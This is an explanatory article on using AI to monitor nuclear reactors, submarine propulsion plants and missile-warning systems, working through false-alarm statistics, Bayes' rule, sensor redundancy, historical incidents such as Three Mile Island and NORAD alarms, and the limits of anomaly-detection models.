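# AI monitoring of nuclear plants, submarine reactors and missile warning, and the risk of false alarms

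## What is monitored, and what counts as a false alarm

Sensors in nuclear reactors constantly measure temperature, pressure and radiation, and sensors in missile-warning networks constantly check for the heat of a rocket's exhaust. Software turns the measurements into alarms, and people decide what an alarm means and how to respond. For decades that software followed fixed rules, but artificial intelligence (AI), meaning programs that learn patterns from data, is now starting to do part of its work. A false alarm is an alarm for a fault or an attack that is not happening, and its consequences depend heavily on where it occurs.

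### A control room, a submarine and a warning centre

In a nuclear power station, a chain reaction in the fuel produces heat, water carries the heat away, and steam turns a turbine that generates electricity. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, requires instruments that cover normal running, foreseeable upsets and accidents. These must track the fission process, the state of the reactor core, the boundary that holds the pressurised coolant, and the containment around it. In practice they measure neutron counts, temperatures, pressures, water levels and flow rates. Operators in a control room follow the readings on gauges, displays and annunciators (panels of labelled warning lights). An operator who gets an alarm can check it against another instrument, adjust a pump or valve, lower the power, or shut the reactor down.

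A scram, or reactor trip, is a rapid shutdown of a reactor. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, move quickly into the core and stop the chain reaction. According to the engineering article *SCRAM*, they drop in from the top in a pressurised water reactor and enter from the bottom in a boiling water reactor. Decaying fission products in the fuel still give off some heat, so the plant has to keep cooling it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Scram* glossary entry covers both manual and automatic shutdowns. In an automatic scram, a reactor protection system trips the reactor as soon as a measurement passes a fixed limit, without anyone's approval.

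A nuclear submarine has a smaller reactor, which makes steam to drive the propeller and the generators that supply the boat's electricity. Its instruments measure much the same quantities as those ashore, along with the condition of turbines, pumps and switchboards. The alarms go to a handful of watchkeepers at the propulsion controls. The watchkeepers can also scram the reactor, but at sea this removes the main source of propulsion and leaves the boat dependent on its battery and, if it can get air, a diesel generator. Navies publish very little about how these plants raise alarms.

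Missile-warning staff watch for a danger outside their own installation. In the United States, infrared satellites detect a rocket's heat within minutes of lift-off, while its motor is still burning. Ground radars then track the missile, according to Cortino and Murphy's *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026). The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* lists four steps between those sensors and a decision: surveillance, correlation of the readings with each other and with intelligence, warning, and assessment. During the warning step, staff speak with the sensor sites to confirm what their displays show. For an attack on North America, the assessment rests on the sensor data and the judgment of the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command. The assessment then goes by emergency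 conference call to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The response can range from protecting the forces to launching nuclear weapons.

The assessors look for agreement between two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. The military and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) call this rule dual phenomenology.

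Early warning is the first stage of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the system through which leaders receive warnings and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Harvey (2024), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, lists four functions: detecting and characterising an attack, bringing the president and senior advisers into conference, sending an authenticated order to the forces, and keeping control of the forces that survive. Most of the public detail concerns the American system, which has some 250 components that the armed services added piecemeal over decades. It has to meet two conflicting demands, known as "always/never". The military must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate without one. The president alone makes the decision, and according to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear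 Command and Control* the procedure is meant to take minutes. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe Russia's system as comparable to the American one in age and scale, China's as simpler and newer, and those of India and Pakistan as more centralised.

### From sensor to action

Monitoring follows the same steps in all three settings. A sensor turns something physical into a signal. Signal processing removes noise, combines readings and compares the result with a limit or a known pattern. If the result passes the alarm threshold, which engineers set in advance, an alarm goes to a person, who looks for other evidence and judges whether the alarm is true. Someone with the authority to act then decides whether to do so.

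A reactor protection system acts without human assessment. Engineers accept this because shutting down a power plant's reactor is normally the safer choice, and operators can restart it after a needless shutdown. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile, so human assessment is the most important step in nuclear command. A submarine fits neither case well, since an emergency shutdown that protects the reactor may endanger the boat.

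### Two kinds of error

The opposite of a false alarm is a missed detection, in which a real fault or attack sets off no alarm. Statisticians call the two errors false positives and false negatives.

A false missile warning can arise at more than one stage. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly redacted 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. The instruction distinguishes detection, which means picking out a launch against a background of aurora, solar glare and interference, from discrimination, which means working out whether the launch threatens anyone. If the system reports glare as a launch, the false alarm arises at the detection stage. A false alarm can also arise at the discrimination stage without any sensor failing, for example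 if satellites accurately measure the launch of a research rocket but an analyst or a program wrongly concludes that it is heading for North America.

A drifting pressure gauge can trip a reactor in which the pressure is normal, which is a clear false alarm. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a less obvious case. An operator uses AI to decide which turbine maintenance to cut, the turbine then trips more often without good reason, and each time the reactor trips after it. The reactor's protection works correctly, but the shutdowns are unnecessary and each one puts needless demand on safety systems.

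Reducing one error usually increases the other, because harmless and dangerous readings overlap. Imagine a program that scores readings from cooling pumps between 0 and 100, with higher scores for pumps that look closer to failure. Say that 50 out of 1,000 readings from healthy pumps score above 60, and so do 95 out of 100 readings from failing ones. A threshold of 60 then gives 50 false alarms and 5 missed faults. Raise it to 80, and perhaps only 10 healthy readings still pass, but only 75 of the faulty ones do: 10 false alarms, and 25 missed faults. (What share of all alarms is false depends also on the base rate, meaning how often the real event occurs.)

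Strategic Command's instruction describes the same trade-off. Commanders can adjust the rate of mistaken reports against the ability to detect, but they can never bring that rate to zero. Short-range missiles aimed at troops in a region have very short flight times, so commanders want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. For a nuclear attack on the United States, they want a warning that is "unambiguous", a word the instruction uses repeatedly and Hayes considers unrealistic, since real-world information is normally degraded. In peacetime, an operator at a regional warning site has to take two separate actions to release a missile report. In a crisis, when a mistaken report would do the most harm, the site commander may cut that to one.

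Reducing both false alarms and missed detections requires better information, either from a more precise sensor or from a model that better distinguishes real events from harmless readings. A second, independent sensor greatly reduces false alarms, but strictly requiring both sensors to agree can delay or prevent confirmation of a real attack. Radar detects a missile later than a satellite does, and if the radar is out of action, the attack may stay unconfirmed.

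### The jobs an AI model can do

An AI model can do four jobs in this chain. The most limited is to flag anomalies. The model learns what normal readings look like and marks departures from them, such as a bearing temperature that no longer follows the machine's load, without naming a cause. It can also classify objects or faults, for example by labelling a hot spot in an infrared image as a missile, an aircraft's afterburner or reflected sunlight. It can summarise or recommend, by condensing many inputs into a short account of the situation or a ranked list of options. Finally, it can act, by closing a valve, inserting control rods or, in principle, transmitting a launch order.

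Decision support is software that filters, summarises or recommends but does not act. Saltini and colleagues include automated analysis of warning data and software that presents options to leaders. These tools differ in how much they leave to people. An operator who gets an anomaly flag still has to find out what happened, whereas software that labels a signal "missile" has already done much of that work. A summary may omit the one reading that would have raised a doubt.

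Policy writers describe a person's role in an automated system as in, on or out of the loop. A human is in the loop if the system cannot act until a person decides that it should. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop if nobody can step in. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces the definition of "in the loop" to US weapons policy of 2012, but *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, cautions that the phrase does not appear in the Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. An earlier version of that directive gives a clear example of "on the loop" by allowing human-supervised weapons to select and engage targets by themselves when defending a crewed ship or base against attacks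 too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but they have not agreed on what that involves.

For civil reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* has a scale that lines up fairly well with the loop. At the levels of "insight" and "collaboration", a person makes the decision with a machine's help, which corresponds to flagging, classifying and recommending with a human in the loop. At "operation", the machine decides under supervision, and at "fully autonomous" it needs none. An ordinary reactor protection system has no place among these AI levels, although it acts with no one's consent, because engineers fixed both its limits and its response beforehand. In an autonomous system, both come out of training on data. (The commission is now replacing "AI"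 with "Super Intelligence" in its publications, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence* page explains, under an executive order of September 2026. The technology is the same.)

These labels can mislead. Someone who must approve an output but has no time to check it is only nominally in the loop. For this reason, the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators sort AI uses partly by whether staff can verify a result before anyone acts on it. A model that only filters can also determine the outcome, because if it scores a real fault below the threshold, no alarm reaches the person in the control room who would decide how to respond.

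### Why operators want AI, and what a mistake costs

AI is attractive mainly because sensors produce more data than people can read in the time they have. Agahi (2026) makes this case in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* for missile warning, where today's systems are semi-automated and people still interpret the results. He adds that AI might help to weed out false alarms. Hayes cites roughly six to 20 missiles detected in a quiet shift at Buckley, the Colorado base that operates the infrared satellites, and hundreds in a day during recent wars. An intercontinental missile can reach the United States in under thirty minutes, so any time software saves in sorting the data gives leaders longer to think. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" (quoted by the Congressional Research Service). At power plants,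 the regulators also see a use for AI in analysing larger volumes of data. They add that it could do jobs that until recently needed a person, some of them in hazardous areas. Staffing is probably a stronger motive on a submarine, which has a small crew and no specialist to call in, though there is little public evidence on this.

The harm from a false alarm varies so much that no single threshold policy could suit all three settings. At a power plant, a needless scram stops electricity generation until the operators find the cause and restart the reactor, and the owner can put a price on the lost output. A submarine whose reactor scrams needlessly loses its main propulsion, possibly while deep or close to an adversary, and has no grid to fall back on. A false missile warning does no damage by itself, but if leaders believed it and retaliated, they would launch a nuclear strike on a state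 that had not attacked, and that state would very likely strike back. Missing a real attack would also be catastrophic, but the United States spreads its weapons among silos, bombers and submarines so that some survive a first strike, and a president could still respond after the warheads had landed. This is a strong reason to demand more evidence before a strategic warning than before a reactor trip, even if that delays the warning.

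## Why accurate detectors of rare events give mostly false alarms

An alarm from a very accurate sensor is still almost certainly false if the sensor's errors, though rare, are far more common than the event it is meant to detect. No state has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, so every warning of such an attack has been false, and the sensors still run for thousands of uneventful hours a year in which another false alarm could occur. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, shows how large the effect is.

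### Bayes' rule for an alarm

There are two ways to calculate the chance that an attack and an alarm occur in the same hour. One can multiply the chance of an attack by the chance that an attack sets off the alarm, or multiply the chance of an alarm by the chance that an alarm is real. Both give the same number. If the upright bar stands for "given", then

P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) = P(alarm) × P(attack | alarm)

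The same equation holds with "no attack" in place of "attack". Dividing the one by the other gets rid of P(alarm) and leaves Bayes' rule in its odds form:

P(attack | alarm) / P(no attack | alarm) = [P(attack) / P(no attack)] × [P(alarm | attack) / P(alarm | no attack)]

The odds of an attack after the alarm are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely the alarm is to sound during an attack than when there is none.

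Suppose the chance of an attack in a given hour is 1 in 10 million, and a sensor detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm in 1 hour out of 10,000. These round figures are illustrative and describe no real system. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.0001, or 9,900. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 10 million by 9,900 gives odds of about 1 to 1,000, so after one alarm the chance of a real attack is about 0.1%.

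Counting hours gives the same answer. In ten million hours, or roughly 1,140 years, one would expect a single attack, which the sensor would almost certainly report, and about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm raises the probability of an attack nearly 10,000-fold, but an attack is still unlikely because the initial probability was so low.

According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), AI could reduce both false alarms and missed detections in early warning because it can process large amounts of data quickly. In this example, reducing false alarms would help much more. Even if the sensor caught every attack, the chance that an alarm meant a real attack would still be 0.1%. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise that chance to 1%, and cutting them a thousandfold would raise it to about one half. The tenfold cut would be very worthwhile, because a false alarm would come once in eleven years instead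 of once in fourteen months, but officers would still be right to doubt each alarm.

### What a second sensor adds

Early-warning centres deal with this mainly by asking for a second kind of evidence. Suppose that a radar with the same error rates as the satellite also reports an attack, and that the two sensors never err for the same reason. Their likelihood ratios then multiply, which raises the odds of a real attack to almost 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%. Requiring both reports makes the centre miss slightly more attacks, because only 98% of attacks trigger both sensors.

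If 1% of the satellite's false alarms also trip the radar, the chance that a joint alarm signals a real attack falls to about 9%. The two sensors then give a joint false alarm once in a million hours instead of once in 100 million, and the radar's report multiplies the odds of an attack by only 99.

| Evidence (illustrative figures) | Hours per false report | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
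| One sensor | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two sensors, 10% of false alarms shared | 100,000 | 1% |
| Two sensors, 1% of false alarms shared | 1 million | 9% |
| Two fully independent sensors | 100 million | 91% |

Dual phenomenology is meant to keep the shared fraction small. Sunlight on high cloud can look like a rocket's exhaust to an infrared satellite, but it gives a radar nothing to track. A second satellite of the same design would be a much weaker check, and a second message from the same satellite would be no check at all. Under the Strategic Command instruction that Hayes examined, the correlation centre deletes such duplicates, which arise because sensor reports travel by both a fast link and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack.

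In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Marsh (1985) calculated how long it would take for two serious false alarms at NORAD to overlap for three minutes, the time needed to launch a retaliatory strike. Marsh assumed that such alarms arrive at random and independently, at a rate of one a year. For intercontinental missiles, an overlap would take at least 19,467 years, compared with about one year for a single false alarm.

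That figure holds only if the two systems' false alarms are independent. If one false alarm in a hundred set off both systems, the wait would fall to about a century. Marsh's data also fit the assumption badly. The rate came from six alarms between 1978 and 1980. In all six, the sensor sites' displays showed no launch, which suggests that the fault was in the equipment that processed their reports.

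Two sensors give no protection against that kind of fault. In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Barrett cites the faulty computer chip that signalled a missile attack at NORAD in 1980. He adds that some real events, such as the launch of a long-range missile with a conventional warhead, could resemble an attack on both satellite and radar. Both sensors would then be working correctly, but their agreement would show only that a missile was in flight.

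A single AI model that combines infrared and radar data into one score could bring back the shared failures that engineers use two sensors to avoid, because a flaw in its training affects how it reads both. A strong but false infrared signal from the satellite might also lead the model to treat faint radar clutter as a track, so the radar would seem to confirm the satellite's error. Showing the infrared and radar results on separate displays would not help if the same model produced both.

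A model that fuses the raw readings from two sensors may detect attacks that neither sensor would report alone, but its reliability is much harder to establish. Engineers can measure a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 hours within a few years, and if two sensors are independent, they can multiply the two rates to get 1 in 100 million. They would have to measure a fused model's rate directly, and 100 million hours is more than 11,000 years. Simulated data would speed this up, but only for the kinds of error that someone had thought to simulate.

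Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposes using AI to look for evidence that an alert is false. Such evidence can be very strong. If a satellite reports an attack but a working radar that would catch 99% of attacks finds nothing, then by Bayes' rule the odds of a real attack fall by a factor of about 100. The size of the supposed attack matters too. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a satellite alarm in 1983, reasoned that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. Sankaran suggests training the algorithm on past false alerts, but few of these are on the public record, and the next one may well have a new cause.

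### How sure is sure enough?

Even a 0.1% chance can justify action if acting is cheap and failing to act is ruinous. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, C_FP the cost of acting on a false alarm, and C_FN the cost of not acting on a real event. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. It is better to act when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

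If a needless trip of a land reactor does 1 unit of harm and failing to trip in a real emergency does 10,000 (these figures are also illustrative), tripping is justified when the chance of a real emergency is above about 0.01%. An alarm with only a 0.1% chance of being real is well above that threshold, so automatic trips make sense even if most turn out to be unnecessary.

On a submarine, C_FP, the harm from a needless trip, changes with the boat's situation. Suppose that a needless trip does 1 unit of harm on the surface near home and 1,000 units when the boat is deep or close to an adversary, while failing to trip when necessary does 10,000 units in either case. The threshold for tripping then rises from 0.01% to about 9%. A reading that justifies a trip near home could therefore be too weak to justify one in deep water, so software with one fixed threshold would sometimes be wrong.

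For a retaliatory launch, C_FP is the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake. C_FN is the harm from waiting during a real attack, which is the loss of the missiles and command links that the attack destroys, and with them some of the ability to retaliate. It should not include the other destruction caused by the incoming warheads, because launching does not stop them. If starting a war by mistake is 100 times worse than the loss from waiting, the threshold is 99%, which the two fully independent sensors in the example, at 91%, would not reach.

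People who fear that a first strike would cut the president off from the forces put C_FN much higher, and this is the main argument for being ready to launch before the warheads land. The Carnegie Endowment (2019), a Washington think tank, published an article that instead proposes letting the president order a delayed response, an option it calls "decide under attack". According to the article, rushing to respond creates a risk that the president will fail to answer a real attack or will answer a false one. Under the rule, if leaders can still respond later, C_FN falls and the threshold rises.

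Waiting may also bring better evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* presents a model of an analyst who must either alert a decision maker now or wait to learn more, given how long a response would take. A missile-warning crew faces the same choice between the satellite's report and the radar's. The crew has time to get both reports if the missile is intercontinental, but Marsh found that for a missile launched from a submarine near the coast, the radar's confirmation could come too late for any decision.

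### Why the same alarm is more convincing in a crisis

The calculation starts from the base rate, and people assume a higher one in a crisis. If officers come to think that the chance of an attack in a given hour is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10 million, a single alarm from the same sensor raises their estimate to about 50% instead of 0.1%. If two sensors that share 1% of their false alarms both go off, the estimate is almost 99% instead of 9%, just short of the illustrative threshold for a launch.

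This reasoning is partly sound, since an attack is more likely in a crisis. But officers and leaders rely on an assumed rate that they cannot check. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, spoke of the possibility of Russian nuclear use during the war in Ukraine going "from 5 to 15 per cent", in remarks cited in the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). A shift of that size in the assumed base rate would more than triple the odds that any given alarm was real, although Blinken was not talking about a missile attack on the United States in a particular hour.

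The reverse happened in 1979, when a false alarm at NORAD came at a time of low tension. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, there was some scepticism about the warning from the beginning, and the radar sites reported no attack. Within months the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and tension was far higher. One side may also think there is a crisis when the other does not. Barrett gives the example of Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that Soviet leaders briefly thought was cover for a nuclear strike.

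Warning procedures have sometimes strengthened this effect. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, quote the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence. Any two of them were enough for a high-confidence assessment, so if intelligence already pointed towards war, a warning from one sensor could be enough. In a crisis, staff who feared sabotage could even treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

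This gives intelligence too much weight. A false alarm from a sensor may be over in minutes, but tension lasts for weeks in which nobody attacks. Barrett and colleagues' most likely figure is one grave crisis in 50 years, lasting between 13 and 30 days, so crises fill about 0.1% of the time. Even if attacks came only during crises, being in one would multiply the odds of an attack by roughly 1,000, compared with 9,900 for an alarm from a radar as good as the one in the example.

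### Estimates of the risk of war from a false alarm

Researchers have used false-alarm figures to estimate how likely such a war is, but they have very little data. NORAD released the number of conferences its staff held to assess warnings between 1977 and 1983, and has released nothing comparable since the mid-1980s. Missile display conferences, the lowest level at which staff discuss a possible threat, rose from 43 to 255 a year. Staff held six threat assessment conferences, the next level up, over the whole period.

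*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) modelled the sequence of warning and launch. It found that short-flight missiles would leave almost no time to tell a false alarm from an attack unless a state adopted launch on warning. A state with that posture is prepared to fire on evidence from one kind of sensor, rather than waiting for two as it would under the more cautious launch under attack. The paper saw evidence that both superpowers expected to have to adopt launch on warning in a serious crisis. If they did adopt it, NORAD's data implied about a 50% chance of a false alarm serious enough to trigger a strategic attack during a lengthy crisis.

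The chance of war is well below 50%, because there has to be a crisis first and a leader has to decide to launch. The number of false alarms is also disputed. Marsh had objected to an earlier model in which Sennott and Crissey counted every missile display conference as a false alarm, even though Soviet missile tests, more sensitive equipment and new rules on when to hold a conference also raised the total. There were 999 false alarms in the seven years by their definition and six by Marsh's.

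Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly probability of an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, including the chance that a crisis occurs. They used a fault tree, a method from reactor safety that breaks a disaster into the events that must combine to produce it. In calm times, a false alarm leads to war only if it rises from a threat assessment conference to the national leaders and they decide to launch. In a crisis, an alarm at the lowest level can also reach them if staff do not resolve it before the time for a decision runs out. For each route, the yearly rate of war is the rate of false alarms multiplied by the probability of each later step, and the total is the sum over all routes. The figures below come from the study and its *Appendix and Supplement* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013).

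| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conferences | 43 to 255 a year | NORAD, 1977–83 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 0 or 2 a year | NORAD, 1977–83 |
| Chance of a US-Russia crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | Cuban Missile Crisis as one case in 50 years |
| Chance that leaders launch on a false alarm, in calm times | 1 in 3 on average | One known case, in Russia in 1995, with no launch |
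| The same chance in a crisis | Anywhere from 0 to 100% | No known cases |

The mean estimate was a 2% chance of war a year and the median was 0.9%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the median fell to 0.3%. The risk also depended strongly on the time available for a decision. Barrett and colleagues assumed that staff need about 3.5 minutes on average to resolve a low-level alarm, with some alarms taking much longer. On their formula, about 0.3% of alarms are still open after 20 minutes, which is roughly the decision time they considered most likely in a land-based missile attack on a United States that launches on warning. About 40% are still open after three and a quarter minutes, roughly their most likely time for a submarine-launched attack. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts,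 the median risk would fall to 0.3% a year.

The weakest input is the chance that leaders would launch. One case without a launch is very little evidence, and the formula Barrett and colleagues used turns it into an average probability of one in three, which looks high. They accept that some of their inputs are probably overestimates, but add that the total may still be too low because the model leaves out many ways things could go wrong. They also applied American alarm rates from around 1980 to both countries three decades later.

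If AI halved the number of false alarms, the model's estimate of the risk would fall by less than half. Barrett and colleagues used the number of past alarms that did not reach the leaders to estimate the chance that one would, so fewer past alarms make that chance look higher. This effect comes from the statistical method and doesn't show how a warning crew would behave, although people might trust rarer alarms more.

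### The base rate nobody knows

Reactor engineers can estimate from experience how often a pump fails. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, thinks their methods hold promise for nuclear deterrence but expects significant difficulty in applying them to it. No nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so the only data are years without one. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent war are enough to reject, with 95% confidence, an average probability above about 8% a year. Lower probabilities are consistent with the record, and even at a constant 2% a year there would be a 47% chance of going 37 years without such a war.

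If the yearly chance of an attack were at that 8% limit, or about 1 in 110,000 per hour, a single alarm in the first example would mean an 8% chance of attack instead of 0.1%. Alarms from two fully independent sensors would raise the chance to 99.9%. If the chance before any alarm were 1 in a billion per hour, alarms from the same two sensors would raise it only to 9%. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* accepts that probabilities based on so little evidence may be "fuzzy", and discusses how far a prudent decision should allow for this when a mistake could mean accidental nuclear war. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) set out 14 scenarios and 60 historical incidents in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, but gave no overall probability because analysts disagree about how close those incidents came to war.

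The detection rate is also uncertain, because no one has seen how the sensors would perform in a large attack, when an enemy might jam or destroy them. No one can measure the costs either. A president who thinks that a known readiness to launch quickly helps to deter an attack will set C_FN higher than one who trusts the submarines to survive, and false-alarm data cannot show which of them is right.

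## Power plants: how AI watches a reactor and what regulators require

South Korea's nuclear power plants have had 183 unplanned trips since 2000, about seven a year. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Resilient Autonomous Operation for SMR Abnormal Conditions*, attribute 157 (86%) to abnormal situations, meaning faults and disturbances that push a plant out of its normal range but are less severe than the accidents its designers planned for. The count doesn't separate necessary trips from unnecessary ones. In at least some cases, though, a quicker diagnosis might have let operators correct the fault before any reading reached a trip limit, and researchers hope AI can help them make that diagnosis.

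### Fixed limits and voting channels

Engineers choose the fixed limits in a reactor protection system by working out how far each quantity, such as neutron flux or coolant pressure, can go before the fuel or the coolant boundary is at risk. They set the trip limit well short of that point to allow for instrument error and for the time the rods take to move. In most pressurised water reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods up. The system trips the reactor by cutting the magnets' power, so a power failure has the same effect.

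To guard against a single bad gauge, plants measure each important quantity through several separate channels, each with its own sensor, wiring and electronics, and the reactor trips only if enough of them agree. Many plants have four channels and trip on any two. Suppose that each channel has a 1% chance of wrongly calling for a trip over some period and a 1% chance of failing to respond in an emergency, and that the channels fail independently. (These figures are illustrative.)

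| Channels needed for a trip | Chance of a needless trip | Chance of a missed emergency |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 2% | 0.01% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Two of four | 0.06% | 0.0004% |

If a trip requires signals from two of four channels, a needless trip occurs only when two channels give false signals at once, and an emergency is missed only when three channels are dead. Both errors are much rarer than with a single channel. Technicians can also take one channel out of service for testing while the other three keep working. But the low error rates depend on the channels failing independently, just as they do for a satellite and a radar. Four gauges with the same calibration error would all be wrong together, so designers also have the system measure different quantities that can reveal the same accident.

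### Three Mile Island

The worst accident at an American commercial reactor began on 28 March 1979, when the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor coolant rose, a relief valve opened to relieve it, and the protection system correctly shut down the reactor within about eight seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours.

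A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators assumed the valve had closed. But the light showed only the command, and no instrument on the panel directly measured the valve's position. The water level was rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the coolant's pressure, because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into it. The operators had learned in training to avoid overfilling that tank, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. About half the core melted, although the containment kept in most of the radioactive material.

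The presidential commission that investigated the accident reported that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and that the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. Many of the alarms correctly indicated the ordinary consequences of a trip, but they did much the same harm as false alarms because the operators had to find the few that mattered among them.

Software that compared the valve light with other readings might have caught the contradiction early, because pressure was falling and the pipe downstream of the valve was hot. The operators checked the pipe's temperature but attributed the heat to a valve that had been leaking into it before the accident. An AI model trained on data from the weeks before the accident would also have learned that a warm pipe was normal, although the further rise might still have stood out. Using AI to reduce the number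 of alarms would be riskier, because a filter that had learned to hide the usual alarms after a trip could also hide the first sign that this trip was different.

### How an AI model spots a fault

Most AI monitoring of reactors relies on anomaly detection. In *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring of Boiling Water Reactor* (2025), Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues built a detector for recirculation pumps, which drive water through the core of a boiling water reactor. They built it at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to find out what such tools can do. All the data came from an NRC training simulator.

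To teach the model what normal operation looks like, the researchers ran the simulator at full power for about four hours and recorded it every second. From 46 quantities they picked seven: the reactor's power, and the flow and two seal pressures of each of two pumps. They fed short windows of these readings to an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Because the network was trained only on normal data, it became good at reconstructing readings that fit together in the usual way, such as power that moves with pump flow.

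Given a new window, the network produces its own version of every reading. The software then measures the gap between the two as a mean squared error:

error = (1/N) × Σ (actual reading − rebuilt reading)²

Here N is the number of readings compared. Because the gaps are squared, a gap of 3 adds nine times as much as a gap of 1, and a quantity measured in thousands can far outweigh one measured in tens. Villarreal and colleagues suggest rescaling the readings if developers add more kinds of sensor.

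The researchers first set the alarm threshold at the largest error in the training data. Random variation in normal readings could still set off the alarm, so they doubled the threshold. A higher threshold makes small faults harder to detect because they produce only small errors.

A second network then identifies which of six faults has occurred. It was trained on 3,000 short simulated runs, 500 for each fault, and was right 99.92% of the time. It was not trained on normal operation and always picks one of the six faults. If the first network raised a false alarm, the second would still label it as one of those faults, which could make the alarm more convincing.

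In 27 one-hour test runs, the two networks together found and correctly named every fault. Detection took 7.4 seconds on average and 42.5 seconds at the 95th percentile.

These results don't include a false-alarm rate. The 99.92% measures how well the second network tells faults apart once there is a fault, but Bayes' rule requires the rate at which the first network raises alarms when there is no fault. The test runs contain only about eight and a half hours of normal running before the faults begin. Even if the detector raised no alarms in that time, the data would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly one false alarm every three hours. At that rate, a reactor that runs for 18 months between refuellings would have more than 4,000 false alarms. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that would take months of data from a working plant.

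### Where anomaly detection breaks down

Villarreal and colleagues also tested a seventh fault, a leaking heat-exchanger tube. The detector could not tell the leak from normal operation because none of the seven readings captured its effects, so adjusting the threshold would not have helped. The developers would have needed to choose different readings, which they could do only if they had thought of that fault beforehand. Adding the leak to the second network's training also made that network worse at naming the original six faults.

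Serious faults are so rare in real plants that developers have to simulate most of their training examples. In this study every training fault started instantly, and the researchers don't know how the second network would respond to one that developed slowly. Simulated readings are also much cleaner than real ones, and a network may learn quirks of the simulator as well as the behavior of the reactor. Nobody had tested either network on data from a real plant.

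Distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use, is more likely to cause false alarms. The detector was trained only on full-power data, but reactors also run at reduced power, and some lower their output gradually before refuelling. A new pump can also work properly and still behave differently from the old one. In each case, a model could raise false alarms until engineers retrained it.

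Retraining the model can hide sensor drift. Suppose a pressure gauge's reading rises by 0.1% a month. If engineers retrain the model every month, each new version treats the latest error as normal, and after five years the gauge reads 6% too high without having triggered an alarm. If they never retrain it, the model will eventually report a pump fault when the gauge is faulty. Comparing each sensor's reading with its own prediction helps, because if only one reading is far from its prediction, that sensor is probably faulty.

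In a 2024 paper on AI, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission say that no method yet exists for calculating the probability that an AI component will fail. They add that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give any significant assurance of safety. Engineers can test a trip circuit against every combination of its few inputs, but a network that reads seven sensors over ten seconds takes in 70 numbers, and no test could cover every combination of their possible values.

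### A needless trip and a missed fault

A 1,000-megawatt reactor that stays shut for two days after a needless trip loses 48,000 megawatt-hours of output, worth $2.4 million at an illustrative price of $50 per megawatt-hour. The clean-up at Three Mile Island lasted until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. If those were the only costs, the rule for acting on an alarm would justify a trip whenever the chance of such an accident was above about 0.24%. Including harm to the public would lower that threshold.

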